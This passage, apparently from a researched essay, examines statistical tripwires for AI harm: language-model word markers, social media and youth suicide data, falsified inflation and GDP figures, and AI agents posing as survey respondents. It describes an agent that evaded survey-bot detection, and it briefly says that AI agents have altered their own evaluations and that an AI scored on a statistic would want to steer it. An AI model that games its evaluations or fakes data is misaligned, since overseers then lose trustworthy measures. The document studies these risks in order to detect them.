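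Writers avoiding the words can't be the only cause, because the models also changed. GPT-3.5 raised the odds of "delve" appearing about 380-fold when it revised abstracts from the preprint site arXiv. GPT-5 lowered them to 0.7 times the human level.

A flat or falling marker count can hide rising use. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that assisted papers used marker words at 3.5 times the normal rate in early 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026. The overall count would be 25% above normal if 10% of papers were assisted at the first rate or 50% at the second, so use could grow fivefold without changing the total.

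Researchers can update the word list. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) selects new words each year and estimates that 15.3% of abstracts were affected in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tracks antithesis, a sentence pattern, instead of single words. But choosing markers after seeing the data has the same problem as Google Flu Trends, whose engineers picked search terms that happened to fit the data. It would be safer to fix the selection rule in advance and let the words vary, as Kobak's method does.

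The baseline is harder to fix. Kobak's formula, if applied to 2026, would project from 2023 and 2024, when models had already changed the language, so it would show only later changes. Projecting from before 2023 avoids this, but Holzwarth and colleagues accept that such a projection becomes less reliable every year. Word counts therefore worked best as an alarm in the first two or three years.

### Style, ideas and beliefs

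Some of the change is that papers have become more alike in style. In 2022, 92% of biomedical papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained a word from Holzwarth's list, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025, the figures were 96% and 95%. This may benefit a researcher in Seoul or Ankara, because reviewers can no longer so easily mark a paper down for its English. But models do more than correct errors. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models asked to revise an essay replaced far more of its vocabulary than human revisers did.

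There is less evidence that ideas are narrowing. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) cites experiments with 2,200 college-admissions essays, in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety of meaning to the collection as GPT-4's did. Those experiments compared people with a model working alone, but most writers use models for only part of a text. Another study cited in the antithesis paper examined 4,820 student reports and found a more positive tone in those written after ChatGPT's release. GPT rewrites of older reports reproduced several of the changes that study found, which again suggests that the changes came from students using ChatGPT rather than from a change in the students themselves.

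Anderson and colleagues worry that if a model's words can enter people's speech unnoticed, its political or moral leanings might too. This is possible, but the word data don't support it directly. Hardly anyone cares whether they say "mug" or "cup", but people often defend their political views. A chatbot could also change how millions of people vote using only ordinary words, which would leave every series in this section flat. To measure beliefs, researchers have to ask people about them, but AI can now answer opinion surveys too.

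## Youth mental health, suicide and births

Word counts can show that people have picked up a machine's vocabulary, but not whether they are worse off. Health statistics come closer to measuring that, and the spread of social media was a long early test of using them as tripwires. Years before ChatGPT, social media companies were using machine learning to choose which posts each user saw. As their platforms spread, teenagers' mental health got worse in many Western countries. Some of the figures changed enough to set off almost any tripwire, but researchers still disagree about the cause.

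### The rise since about 2012

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) reports that the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 with a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. The suicide rate at ages 10 to 24 rose by 62% from 2007 to 2021 and then fell, according to the CDC's *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group*. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) cites school surveys in which the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell significantly between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of 47 countries and territories. It also describes large increases in anxiety and self-harm that began soon after smartphones made social media available all day.

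The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge are the best-known proponents of the view that social media caused much of this. Twenge pointed out that young adults' mental health diverged from that of older generations at about the time social media spread. Haidt and Rausch add that heavy users have worse mental health. In a British study of 10,904 children aged 14, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one.

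They argue that comparing individuals understates the harm. A girl who quits while her friends stay may end up lonelier, even if all of them would be better off without the platform. In one study, American students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When asked to imagine that most others on campus would quit too, they were willing to pay for everyone, including themselves, to quit.

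Haidt and Rausch also argue that a small average effect can matter a lot at the extremes. On a common wellbeing scale with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, a score below 41 suggests clinical depression, and about 7.7% of people score that low. If cutting down on social media raised everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations, the average improvement in trials, the share would fall by about a third, to 5.0%. But this assumes everyone would benefit equally, including people who hardly use social media.

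Critics have a good reply to the argument from timing. *Happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Layard et al., 2026) points out that young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults' in the rest of the world, where social media is just as common. *World Happiness Report 2026 full country rankings our favourite finding* (Happier Lives Institute, 2026) adds that heavier use seems to explain only a small part of the difference between the United States and Britain. Social media could still do more harm in some cultures than in others, but culture would then be part of the cause.

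The suicide rate was also climbing well before teenagers had smartphones. Garnett and Zehner (2025), in *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*, show that the rate for Americans of all ages rose from 10.8 per 100,000 in 2003 to 14.2 in 2018. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2026), in *The Kids Are All Right Online*, complains that graphs of youth mental health often cover a conveniently short period.

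Candice Odgers, another psychologist, thinks mental-health problems may affect social media use rather than result from it. She wrote in *Nature* that young people who already have such problems use the platforms more, or use them differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the studies Odgers cited don't support this, but accept that some research finds effects in both directions.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who study technology and wellbeing at Cambridge and Oxford, object to the quality of the evidence. Orben led a project by 14 British scholars for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the resulting report, DSIT (2026), finds a lack of high-quality causal evidence on social media, smartphones and AI chatbots. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three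 prominent reports on social media and adolescents and found that they had less than 1% of their sources in common. An expert panel's verdict may therefore depend on which studies it reads.

Part of the disagreement is about where to set the threshold of evidence. Haidt and Rausch want readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, in which the more probable account wins. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in a civil case found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube, according to Politics and Rights Review's *Social Media Ban* (2026). Haidt and Rausch argue that a false alarm would do little damage, since children would only have to wait until 16 to open an account, while a missed harm would do a great deal. But even a false alarm could hurt some children, because some find support online that they can't get offline, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Social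 Media Ban for Under-16s*.

### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Braghieri and colleagues used Facebook's staggered rollout to go beyond comparing trend lines. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges in stages until September 2006, when anyone could join. Students joined quickly, and by September 2005 about 85% of those at colleges with access had a profile. The economists worked out when Facebook reached 775 colleges, partly from archived copies of its front page, and matched those dates to more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008.

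In simplified form, their model is

Y = α(g) + δ(t) + β F(g, t) + controls + error

Y is a student's score on an index of poor mental health. The term α(g) accounts for lasting differences between groups of colleges that got Facebook at different times, and δ(t) for anything that affected all students in a given survey round. F is 1 if Facebook had reached the student's college and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of its arrival. Like the job studies, this one uses difference-in-differences, and its comparison group is the colleges that did not yet have Facebook.

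Facebook's arrival worsened the index by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. That corresponds to depression rising from 25% to 27% of students. The effect was larger after longer exposure and among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those living off campus. Braghieri and colleagues attribute about 24% of the past two decades' increase in severe depression among college students to Facebook, under what they call relatively strong assumptions.

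Selective colleges got Facebook first, and their students already reported worse mental health. A constant difference wouldn't bias the result, but diverging trends would, so the economists checked whether the colleges' trends were already diverging before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey round, who had had Facebook for different lengths of time. This design provides much stronger evidence than a national trend, though it relies on students' own reports, and only 37% of those invited responded on average.

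A yearly national survey could have picked up a change of this size. With simple random sampling and no other noise, detecting a two-point rise from 25% takes about 5,800 students a year, at the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% detection power. But the survey couldn't have separated Facebook's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in those years. Braghieri and colleagues could do so only because Facebook reached some colleges later than others.

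The study by Braghieri and colleagues tests the effect of the platform, not of an algorithm. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the early site had profiles and friends but no feed of content for an algorithm to rank. The harm in their study must have come from something else, most likely students comparing their lives with their classmates'.

### Leaving a platform or changing its ranking

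In another kind of test, researchers ask randomly chosen people to cut down on social media. Haidt and Rausch rely on a pooled analysis of 32 such trials with 5,544 participants. Restricting use reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. Ferguson pooled 27 studies and got an average benefit of only 0.088, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197, which includes zero.

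Haidt and Rausch blame the difference partly on very short trials. When other researchers split Ferguson's data by length, breaks of under a week made people feel worse, by 0.175, while longer breaks made them feel better, by 0.156. This is plausible if heavy users experience something like withdrawal, but a split chosen after the results are known is weaker evidence than one fixed beforehand. The debate continues, and *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health* (Ferguson, August 2026) describes a newer study that found no benefit.

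Braghieri and colleagues raise another problem with trials like these. Participants know whether they have given up social media, and may report feeling better because they expect to. The trials also remove one person at a time from a network that everyone else keeps using, so they can't measure the group effects that Haidt considers most important. The Facebook study could measure them because the platform reached whole campuses.

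Someone who leaves Instagram gives up its photos, messages and contact with strangers as well as its ranking algorithm, so these trials can't isolate the algorithm's effect either. Studies of broadband are even less specific. Haidt and Rausch cite research in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which young people's mental health worsened after fast internet arrived, but anything people do online could have caused the decline.

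To test the effect of a ranking algorithm, researchers have to change the order of the posts and nothing else. Andrew Guess and colleagues did this in cooperation with Meta during the 2020 US election, by switching randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. The experiment was designed to study politics rather than depression, but it suggests that ranking affects how long people stay. Ranking might therefore affect mental health indirectly, if time on the platform is harmful.

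Australia began a much larger test in December 2025, when it barred under-16s from having social media accounts. The ban gives researchers a start date and a natural comparison group of slightly older teenagers. But PhillyVoice's *Can social media bans protect young people's mental health?* (2026) reports that children are finding ways around it. If only three in ten stopped using social media, a benefit of 0.19 standard deviations for each of them would average about 0.06 across the age group. National figures could then stay flat even if Haidt were right.

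### Suicidal users of ChatGPT

The best-known figure for chatbots comes from OpenAI's own records. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put this at 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users.

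Because the signs are so rare, even a small error rate could distort the estimate. OpenAI warns that its detection system has to produce some false positives to find most of the real cases. If the system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, two thirds of the 0.15% would be mistakes.

The figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal, since people already in distress may turn to it for help. With so many users, some will die by suicide after talking to a chatbot even if it has no effect. At the 2024 US suicide rate of 13.7 per 100,000 (KFF, *Suicide Deaths*), about 2,100 of 800 million people would die by suicide every week. In a lawsuit over a single death, the court can examine what the chatbot wrote to that person, but a count of such deaths doesn't show how many would have happened without the chatbot.

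OpenAI's measure would be a very fast indicator, since the company can get it within days, but it would be a poor tripwire because the company controls both the data and the definition. OpenAI says that its tools will change and that later figures may not be comparable. It also changes the chatbot, and in the same announcement it estimated that an update had cut the rate of inadequate responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%.

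A company could learn more by deliberately copying Facebook's accidental experiment and releasing a safety update to randomly chosen regions first. Outside researchers could then compare emergency visits in those regions with visits elsewhere, without reading anyone's conversations.

### How many deaths would set off an alarm

Official death counts don't depend on an AI company's cooperation. A tripwire could compare each year's suicides in the United States with the previous year's count plus the average yearly change. Garnett and Zehner give the counts for 2003 to 2023. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) adds 48,824 deaths for 2024 and a provisional 48,789 for 2025. The 22 yearly changes average an increase of 787 deaths, with a standard deviation of about 940.

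A 5% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of about 1,540 deaths above the baseline (1.64 × 940). For the alarm to go off 80% of the time, AI would have to cause about 2,340 additional deaths in one year (2.49 × 940), which is 4.8% of all suicides in the country, or 45 a week. If AI caused 500 additional deaths, the alarm would go off only about 13% of the time.

The answer depends on which years the designer uses to measure the noise.

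| Years used | Average yearly change | Standard deviation | Yearly rise that triggers the alarm | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2018 | +1,120 | 490 | 1,930 | 1,230 |
| 2018–2025 | +60 | 1,280 | 2,160 | 3,180 |
| 2003–2025 | +790 | 940 | 2,330 | 2,340 |

Someone designing the tripwire in 2018 would have thought it almost twice as sensitive as the full record suggests. It would then have gone off in 2021, when deaths rose by 2,204. But that rise was mostly a rebound from an unusually low count in 2020, and the total was still below the 2018 total.

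The same arithmetic can be applied to smaller changes, such as the fall of about 500 suicides in 2024. HealthDay's *Suicide deaths fell slightly in 2024, CDC reports* (2025) quotes the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as saying it was unclear whether this was "a blip". The count was about 1,280, or 1.4 standard deviations, below a baseline that assumed a rise of 787. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large about one year in eleven.

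The CDC usually releases final figures 11 months after the year ends, and it published the provisional count for 2025 in July 2026. On that provisional schedule, an effect that began in January 2026 would show up in an annual count in July 2027. At 2,340 deaths a year, it would have caused about 3,500 deaths by then.

Using the latest weekly records would save time, but they are incomplete. Cisewski, Ahmad and Rossen (2025), in *Timeliness of Death Certificate Data by Jurisdiction and Selected Causes of Death*, find that only 33% of suicide records are available after four weeks and 78% after eight, because these deaths often need an investigation. It takes 19 weeks to reach 95%, and the missing 5% is still as large as the effect the tripwire is meant to detect. Analysts can correct for the usual delay, but if one large state reported later than usual, the error in the correction could be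 large enough to hide a real rise.

Narrowing the series to young people makes it more sensitive to harm among them. In 2023, 6,417 Americans aged 10 to 24 died by suicide. If their deaths varied only by chance, the minimum detectable effect from one year to the next would be about 280 deaths, or 4.4%. The real minimum is probably higher, since the national count varies three times as much as chance alone would produce.

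A slow rise could still fail to trigger such an alarm. The 62% increase from 2007 to 2021 averages 3.5% a year, which is below even that optimistic minimum. By 2021 it amounted to roughly 2,500 additional deaths a year, but each year's baseline would have included the previous year's rise. An alarm with a baseline fixed at the 2007 level would have detected the increase, but it would also have responded to the effects of every other slow change in young people's lives.

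Hospitals provide a faster indicator. The CDC usually receives emergency-department records within 24 hours of a visit, according to *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* by Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues. At ages 12 to 17, suspected attempts fell from 99.6 per 10,000 emergency visits in 2021 to 73.3 in 2024, while chatbots were spreading rapidly. They then rose 8% to 78.9 in 2025. Most of that rise came from a 5% fall in teenagers' visits for all reasons, as the number of suspected attempts grew by only 2%. A tripwire on this ratio could therefore go off because a mild flu season reduced other visits.

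Deaths and hospital visits also show only the net effect. If chatbots led some people to take their lives and persuaded an equal number to seek help, both series would stay flat. Researchers would have to study the conversations to detect these opposing effects.

### Births

Births are the slowest of these indicators to respond. Pregnancy takes nine months, and most couples spend years together before having a child. If AI companions (chatbots designed to act as friends or partners) kept people from dating in 2026, births might not fall until 2030 or later. The CDC publishes provisional birth estimates, but releasing them a few months sooner would hardly shorten this delay.

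The United States has roughly 3.6 million births a year, and chance alone would move that total by only about 0.05%. An effect of AI would still be hard to identify, because housing costs, contraception, education, immigration and the age at which people marry also affect births over years. Annual US births peaked in 2007. Apple began selling the iPhone that June, and a deep recession began in December. Both could have reduced births in the following years, and the national total alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

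Comparing places might work better, as it did for Facebook. Phone networks reached some areas before others, so researchers could check whether births fell earlier there. AI companions are harder to study this way, because anyone with a phone can download one on the day it is released.

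## Falsified and contaminated statistics

A tripwire based on an inflation rate or a GDP figure works only if the figure is reliable. Government offices produce these figures through long calculations, and outsiders usually see only the result, whereas a birth or a death leaves a certificate that somebody can check later. Some governments have published false figures for years, and AI systems can now fill in the survey questionnaires used to produce many others.

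### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Central banks had noticed that spending rose and fell with the amount of money in the economy, so they tried to steer spending by limiting that amount. Banks moved business into forms that the limits didn't cover, and the relationship between money and spending weakened. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

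A year later, the psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was President Nixon's campaign against crime, during which police recorded serious offences as minor ones.

This section covers three ways a tripwire can fail. Somebody can falsify the figure, for example by halving the inflation rate before publishing it. People can also change their behavior to keep an accurate figure acceptable. A firm that faces a penalty for dismissing programmers could stop hiring them instead, which would keep the layoff count low. Errors can also get into the data without anyone trying to change the figure, as when someone who is paid a dollar to take a survey lets a chatbot answer it.

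Campbell's law implies that the temptation grows with the response. A tripwire that only starts an inquiry gives few people a reason to cheat. If it could switch off a product that earns billions, the product's maker would want a low reading and its competitors a high one. (An AI that is itself scored on a statistic would have a similar reason to steer it, which the next section takes up.)

### Argentina's inflation rate

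Argentina's inflation passed 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. In January 2007 the government took control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 9.7% that year, while expected inflation in surveys reached 30%.

Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, checked the official figures against supermarket websites. From October 2007 to March 2011, software recorded the price of every product on the site of the country's largest supermarket each day. Cavallo averaged the daily price changes within each category of goods using a geometric mean:

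R(t) = [p₁(t)/p₁(t−1) × p₂(t)/p₂(t−1) × … × pₙ(t)/pₙ(t−1)]^(1/n)

If one brand of milk goes from 10 to 11 pesos and another stays the same, R is √(1.1 × 1.0), or about 1.049, a rise of 4.9%. Multiplying the daily values of R gives an index for milk. Cavallo then combined the category indexes using INDEC's own weights.

Online prices rose by an average of 20.14% a year, compared with 8.38% in the equivalent official index. Over the whole period the online index more than doubled, while the official one rose by 35%.

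To test whether supermarket websites were a reliable guide to inflation, Cavallo compared online and official rates in four other countries. In Chile the online rate was 3.00% and the official rate 3.19%. Even in Venezuela, where prices were rising faster than in Argentina, the two rates were about two points apart, at 27.43% and 29.38%. They were also close in Brazil and Colombia. Within Argentina, a second supermarket with richer customers gave a similar result to the first, and so did a basket of 45 foods chosen to match the one INDEC used to measure extreme poverty.

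The price controls are an example of changing the behaviour behind a figure. They covered 597 products in the main supermarket at one time or another, usually for a few weeks. Shops raised these prices quickly once the controls ended. Over the whole period, the prices of controlled goods rose about as fast as other prices, so the controls can't explain the low official inflation rate.

Cavallo could reproduce the official index quite closely by taking a third of each day's online inflation. The simplest explanation is that somebody left the thousands of individual prices alone and changed the total at the end of the calculation, which only a handful of people would have to know about.

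A tripwire on such a series would lose much of its sensitivity. If officials shrank every movement to a third of its true size, the reported gap between indicator and baseline would reach a threshold of 1.64σ only when the true gap reached 4.92σ. An effect would then have to be 5.76σ, instead of 2.49σ, to set off the alarm 80% of the time. An analyst who suspected this could recalculate σ from the falsified years and lower the threshold to match. But that works only if officials shrink every movement equally, and in Argentina they apparently didn't. When farmers blocked the roads in March 2008, the online price of the basic food basket jumped, while the official price hardly reacted.

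A false price index also distorts the statistics calculated from it. Using online prices, Cavallo estimates that 6.69% of the population was in extreme poverty in early 2011, compared with the official 2.5%, and that the economy grew by roughly 0.5%, compared with the official figure of about 10%. Tripwires on prices, poverty and output would all have failed at the same time. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) dates the deception from 2007 to 2015.

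### Growth figures and night-time lights

Few countries have an independent price index to compare with the official one, but satellites photograph nearly all of them at night. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared these images with reported GDP. The Becker Friedman Institute, in a summary with the same title, gives the coverage as 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. In simplified form, the model is

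ln(GDP) = b ln(L) + cA + dA ln(L) + country effects + year effects + error

L is the brightness of a country's lights and A measures how autocratic it is. The number b is the percentage by which reported GDP rises in a full democracy when light increases by 1%, and d is the extra growth that an autocracy reports for the same increase. If b is 0.3, 10% more light goes with about 3% more GDP in a democracy. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate growth by 35%. At that rate, an autocracy would report about 4% instead of 3%.

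An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), finds that differences in industry, urbanisation and access to electricity, which could make growth in autocracies produce less light, do not account for the gap. Nor do differences in the skill of statistical offices or the other explanations it tests. The gap is larger in years of weak growth and before elections. It appears in investment and government spending, for which governments supply their own numbers, but not in consumption, exports or imports, which household surveys or trading partners can help to check. A fault in the satellites is unlikely to produce this pattern.

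Night lights are a poor measure of yearly growth, though. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, point out that the satellites usually pass at about 1:30 or 3 in the morning, long after people finish their evening shopping. In one experiment in a dark wilderness, a bank of 1,000-watt lamps showed up on only half the nights. American lights have been dimming while GDP grows. The relation between light and output also depends on the period, the satellite and the size of the area. When Gibson and colleagues recalculated the results of the study that introduced economists to this method, changes in light explained 21% of the variation in GDP over time, instead of the 77% first reported.

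They mainly criticize research that converts a change in light into a growth rate for a single district. Random errors that affect democracies and autocracies alike would make Martinez's comparison less precise, but would not create a gap between them. The average exaggeration is therefore believable, but its size is uncertain, and it is not suitable for correcting one country's figure for one year. The earlier version, with fewer years of data, put the exaggeration at 15 to 30% in the most autocratic countries. Democracies may also not be an accurate baseline, because *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) finds that they over-report growth too, and that an overstatement of 1% goes with a 0.5% rise in support for the government. If so, Martinez has measured only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies do.

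Even experts who study a single country with much richer data can disagree widely. China reported growth of 5.0% for 2025. Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026) quotes two lower estimates, one from the Bank of Finland that is about one percentage point lower and one from the research firm Rhodium Group of less than 3%. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy Rightsizing 2025 Looking Ahead to 2026* (2025) notes that one official series showed investment between July and November falling 11% from a year earlier, while another showed investment adding 0.9 percentage points to growth in the third quarter. The two series measure somewhat different things, but Rhodium thinks the statistics office has not convincingly explained the discrepancy.

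Economists at the Federal Reserve disagree with Rhodium. *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia et al., 2025) builds an alternative indicator from factory output, retail sales, property data and other countries' records of their exports to China. The indicator put growth in late 2024 at around 5%, in line with the official figure, while Rhodium's estimate for 2024 was about half that. But the indicator takes its long-run trend from official GDP and uses the other data only to estimate fluctuations around it. If China overstated growth by two percentage points every year, the indicator would overstate it by the same amount.

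Their finding about the 2010s matters more for a tripwire. Their indicator shows growth falling by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovering, while the official figure barely moved. If an AI system had done as much damage to output, published GDP might not have shown it.

### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the BLS commissioner, on 1 August 2025, hours after a jobs report came out (Zahn, *Why is reliable data important for the economy?*, 2025). The report showed only 73,000 new jobs in July and cut the estimates for earlier months by more than 250,000 (The Washington Times, 2025). Trump called the numbers "rigged", but large revisions often occur without manipulation, as the history of GDP shows. According to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025), the commissioner plays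 no part in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before publication.

There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a BLS figure since then. The acting head told staff that their mission was "unchanged", according to Gurley and Ackerman (2025). Trump's first choice as successor, E.J. Antoni, had suggested temporarily suspending the monthly jobs reports, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that his nomination was withdrawn. The BLS has also kept publishing bad news, such as the job losses of November 2026. This is some evidence against crude falsification, but a small adjustment would be much harder to notice.

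Budget cuts may damage the figures more than political orders do. The Center for American Progress calculates that funding for the Bureau of Labor Statistics fell by more than 22% after inflation between 2010 and 2025. If cuts shrink the bureau's survey samples, every threshold based on those surveys would become less sensitive. The dismissal of the bureau's commissioner also weakens any tripwire based on jobs data, because a government that dislikes an alarm can now call the figures rigged and expect many people to believe it.

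### AI respondents in online surveys

Survey answers about trust, loneliness or political beliefs can't be checked against outside data such as shop prices or satellite images. Researchers often collect these answers online from paid participants, and software may now be producing some of them.

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answers online surveys as a consistent, invented person. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that the agent evaded nearly all existing detection methods. Adding 10 to 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have changed the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 US election.

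The numbers are this small because the polls were close. If 1,500 people split 755 to 745, 11 extra answers for the losing side can reverse the result. A tripwire with a sensible threshold is harder to trigger, but not by much. Suppose 50% of people normally agree with a statement and a survey asks 1,500 of them. The sampling standard deviation is 1.3 points, so the 1.64σ threshold is about 52.1%. Roughly 66 fake answers would lift an unchanged 50% to that level and would cost a little over three dollars.

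Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying undetected in a survey company's panel. The better companies follow each account over time and check devices and behaviour for signs of coordination, and Westwood didn't test an agent against all these checks. They also complain that other researchers can't repeat the work because Westwood withheld the code. Their first objection is sound, but they have a conflict of interest, since one of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply.

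Prolific also paid for a study of how common AI answers are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 firms, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). In a trial, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify these results because Prolific hasn't given them the tool.

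In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published their tests for detecting AI agents. They first tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that real people rarely failed but commercial AI agents often failed. They then ran the survey on seven platforms.

| Where respondents came from | Failed at least one of the five tests |
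|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 41.0% |

Chance could explain the difference between Prolific and the in-person group, but not the difference between MTurk and everyone else. Some failures probably came from careless humans, who may behave worse at home, with no researcher present. The suspect answers still changed a result. MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the in-person group did, at 2.33 against 0.86. After Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

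Zhang and colleagues' tests caught every agent whose designer didn't know what the tests were. They never caught an agent built with full knowledge of them, but that agent needed 22.5 minutes and $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. The team reasonably concludes that nobody would run it to earn money. Someone who wanted to move an indicator might still run it, since 66 responses at that price cost about $410.

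Most contamination so far looks accidental, in that the people causing it don't care what the survey finds. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot care survey whose responses jumped from 32 after three weeks to 2,334 in the fourth, most of them suspected to be AI-generated. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, which suggests that many were asking a chatbot for help. People can also be mistaken for bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* cites research that traced apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment.

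The survey behind the US unemployment rate is much better protected, because statisticians choose the addresses and interviewers question the people who live there. AI agents have altered their own evaluations, but this doesn't show that they could alter national statistics.

### Independent series and physical measures

Cavallo's work shows how effective a second series can be. A rule that called for an audit whenever online and official inflation differed by at least five percentage points a year would have flagged Argentina, where the average gap was nearly 12 points, but not Chile or Venezuela. The second series would also be cheap, since *Measuring inflation in Argentina* (Ramírez Muñoz de Toro, Uriarte and colleagues, 2019) puts the cost of a price index built from websites at a thousandth of the usual cost.

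But a government that falsifies its own figures may also try to suppress other people's. In February 2011, Argentine economists who published their own inflation estimates received letters imposing large fines and threatening them with jail, and most of them stopped. Seven provinces announced that they would no longer publish their inflation figures. Cavallo could continue because the software collected Argentine prices from abroad. Private series can also end for ordinary reasons. Inflación Verdadera, the website that grew out of this work, stopped publishing its Argentine index in February 2018 to concentrate on other measurements. And if two series disagree, someone still has to work out which is wrong; the private estimates for China differ from one another by more than a percentage point.

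Trade statistics are easier to check because the exporting and importing countries both record each shipment. CSIS's *Measurement Muddle* describes analysts who distrust Russia's statistics and instead use its trading partners' figures, along with satellite and location data on oil tankers.

Light and electricity use are harder to fake than a number in a spreadsheet, but AI could make them less reliable measures of economic output. Data centres use a great deal of power whether or not their customers produce anything useful. If a country's GDP stagnated while its data centres multiplied, electricity use would make a false report of rapid growth look plausible. In many countries the state owns the power company and could falsify its records too. Physical measures also cannot replace surveys of what people believe.

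### Raw records and secret indicators

If outsiders could recalculate a statistic from the original records, officials could no longer falsify it by changing only the final total, as they probably did in Argentina. They would have to invent thousands of consistent prices. Outsiders can already check average petrol prices in Germany against the prices each station reported. But the original records don't help if they are false themselves. Martinez cites evidence that Chinese provincial officials exaggerated the growth they reported to the national government.

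The main drawback of openness is the risk to privacy. Data from petrol stations raise no such concern, but death certificates and household interviews contain information given in confidence, and fewer people will answer if they expect strangers to read their answers. Statistical offices can limit the risk by admitting only approved researchers to a secure room, though the office then chooses who checks its work. Openness can also help a government manipulate the statistics. According to Cavallo's slides, the Argentine government tried to identify the shops in the official sample before it took over the statistics institute. A government that knows which shops are in the sample can pressure those shops and leave the rest alone.

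The best argument for keeping some indicators secret is that behavior can change once people or AI systems know what is being measured. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents that didn't know about the tests always failed, while the one that did never failed, so they advise researchers to keep changing their tests. Writers likewise began to drop "delve" after researchers named it as a sign of ChatGPT. But an indicator stays secret only until the first public alarm, which reveals what somebody was watching.

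Secrecy also prevents the public from checking the alarm, because nobody outside the ministry can tell whether it set the threshold in advance or chose it after seeing the data. A company whose product the ministry switched off could not properly contest the decision, and people harmed by AI could not find out why no alarm had sounded. Westwood's complaint about Prolific's tool would then apply to a decision that affects a whole country.

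A partial solution is to publish the indicator, threshold and response but keep the sample secret. Everyone would know, for example, that an inquiry starts if the figure rises by two points, but only the statistical office would know which shops or households it had surveyed. If the threshold also has to be secret, the ministry could deposit it with a court or an auditor before the data arrive and publish it after a fixed period. Citizens would still have to wait until then to find out whether the figure had crossed the threshold and the ministry had done nothing.

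## The low-impact AI proposal: a penalty on billions of world variables

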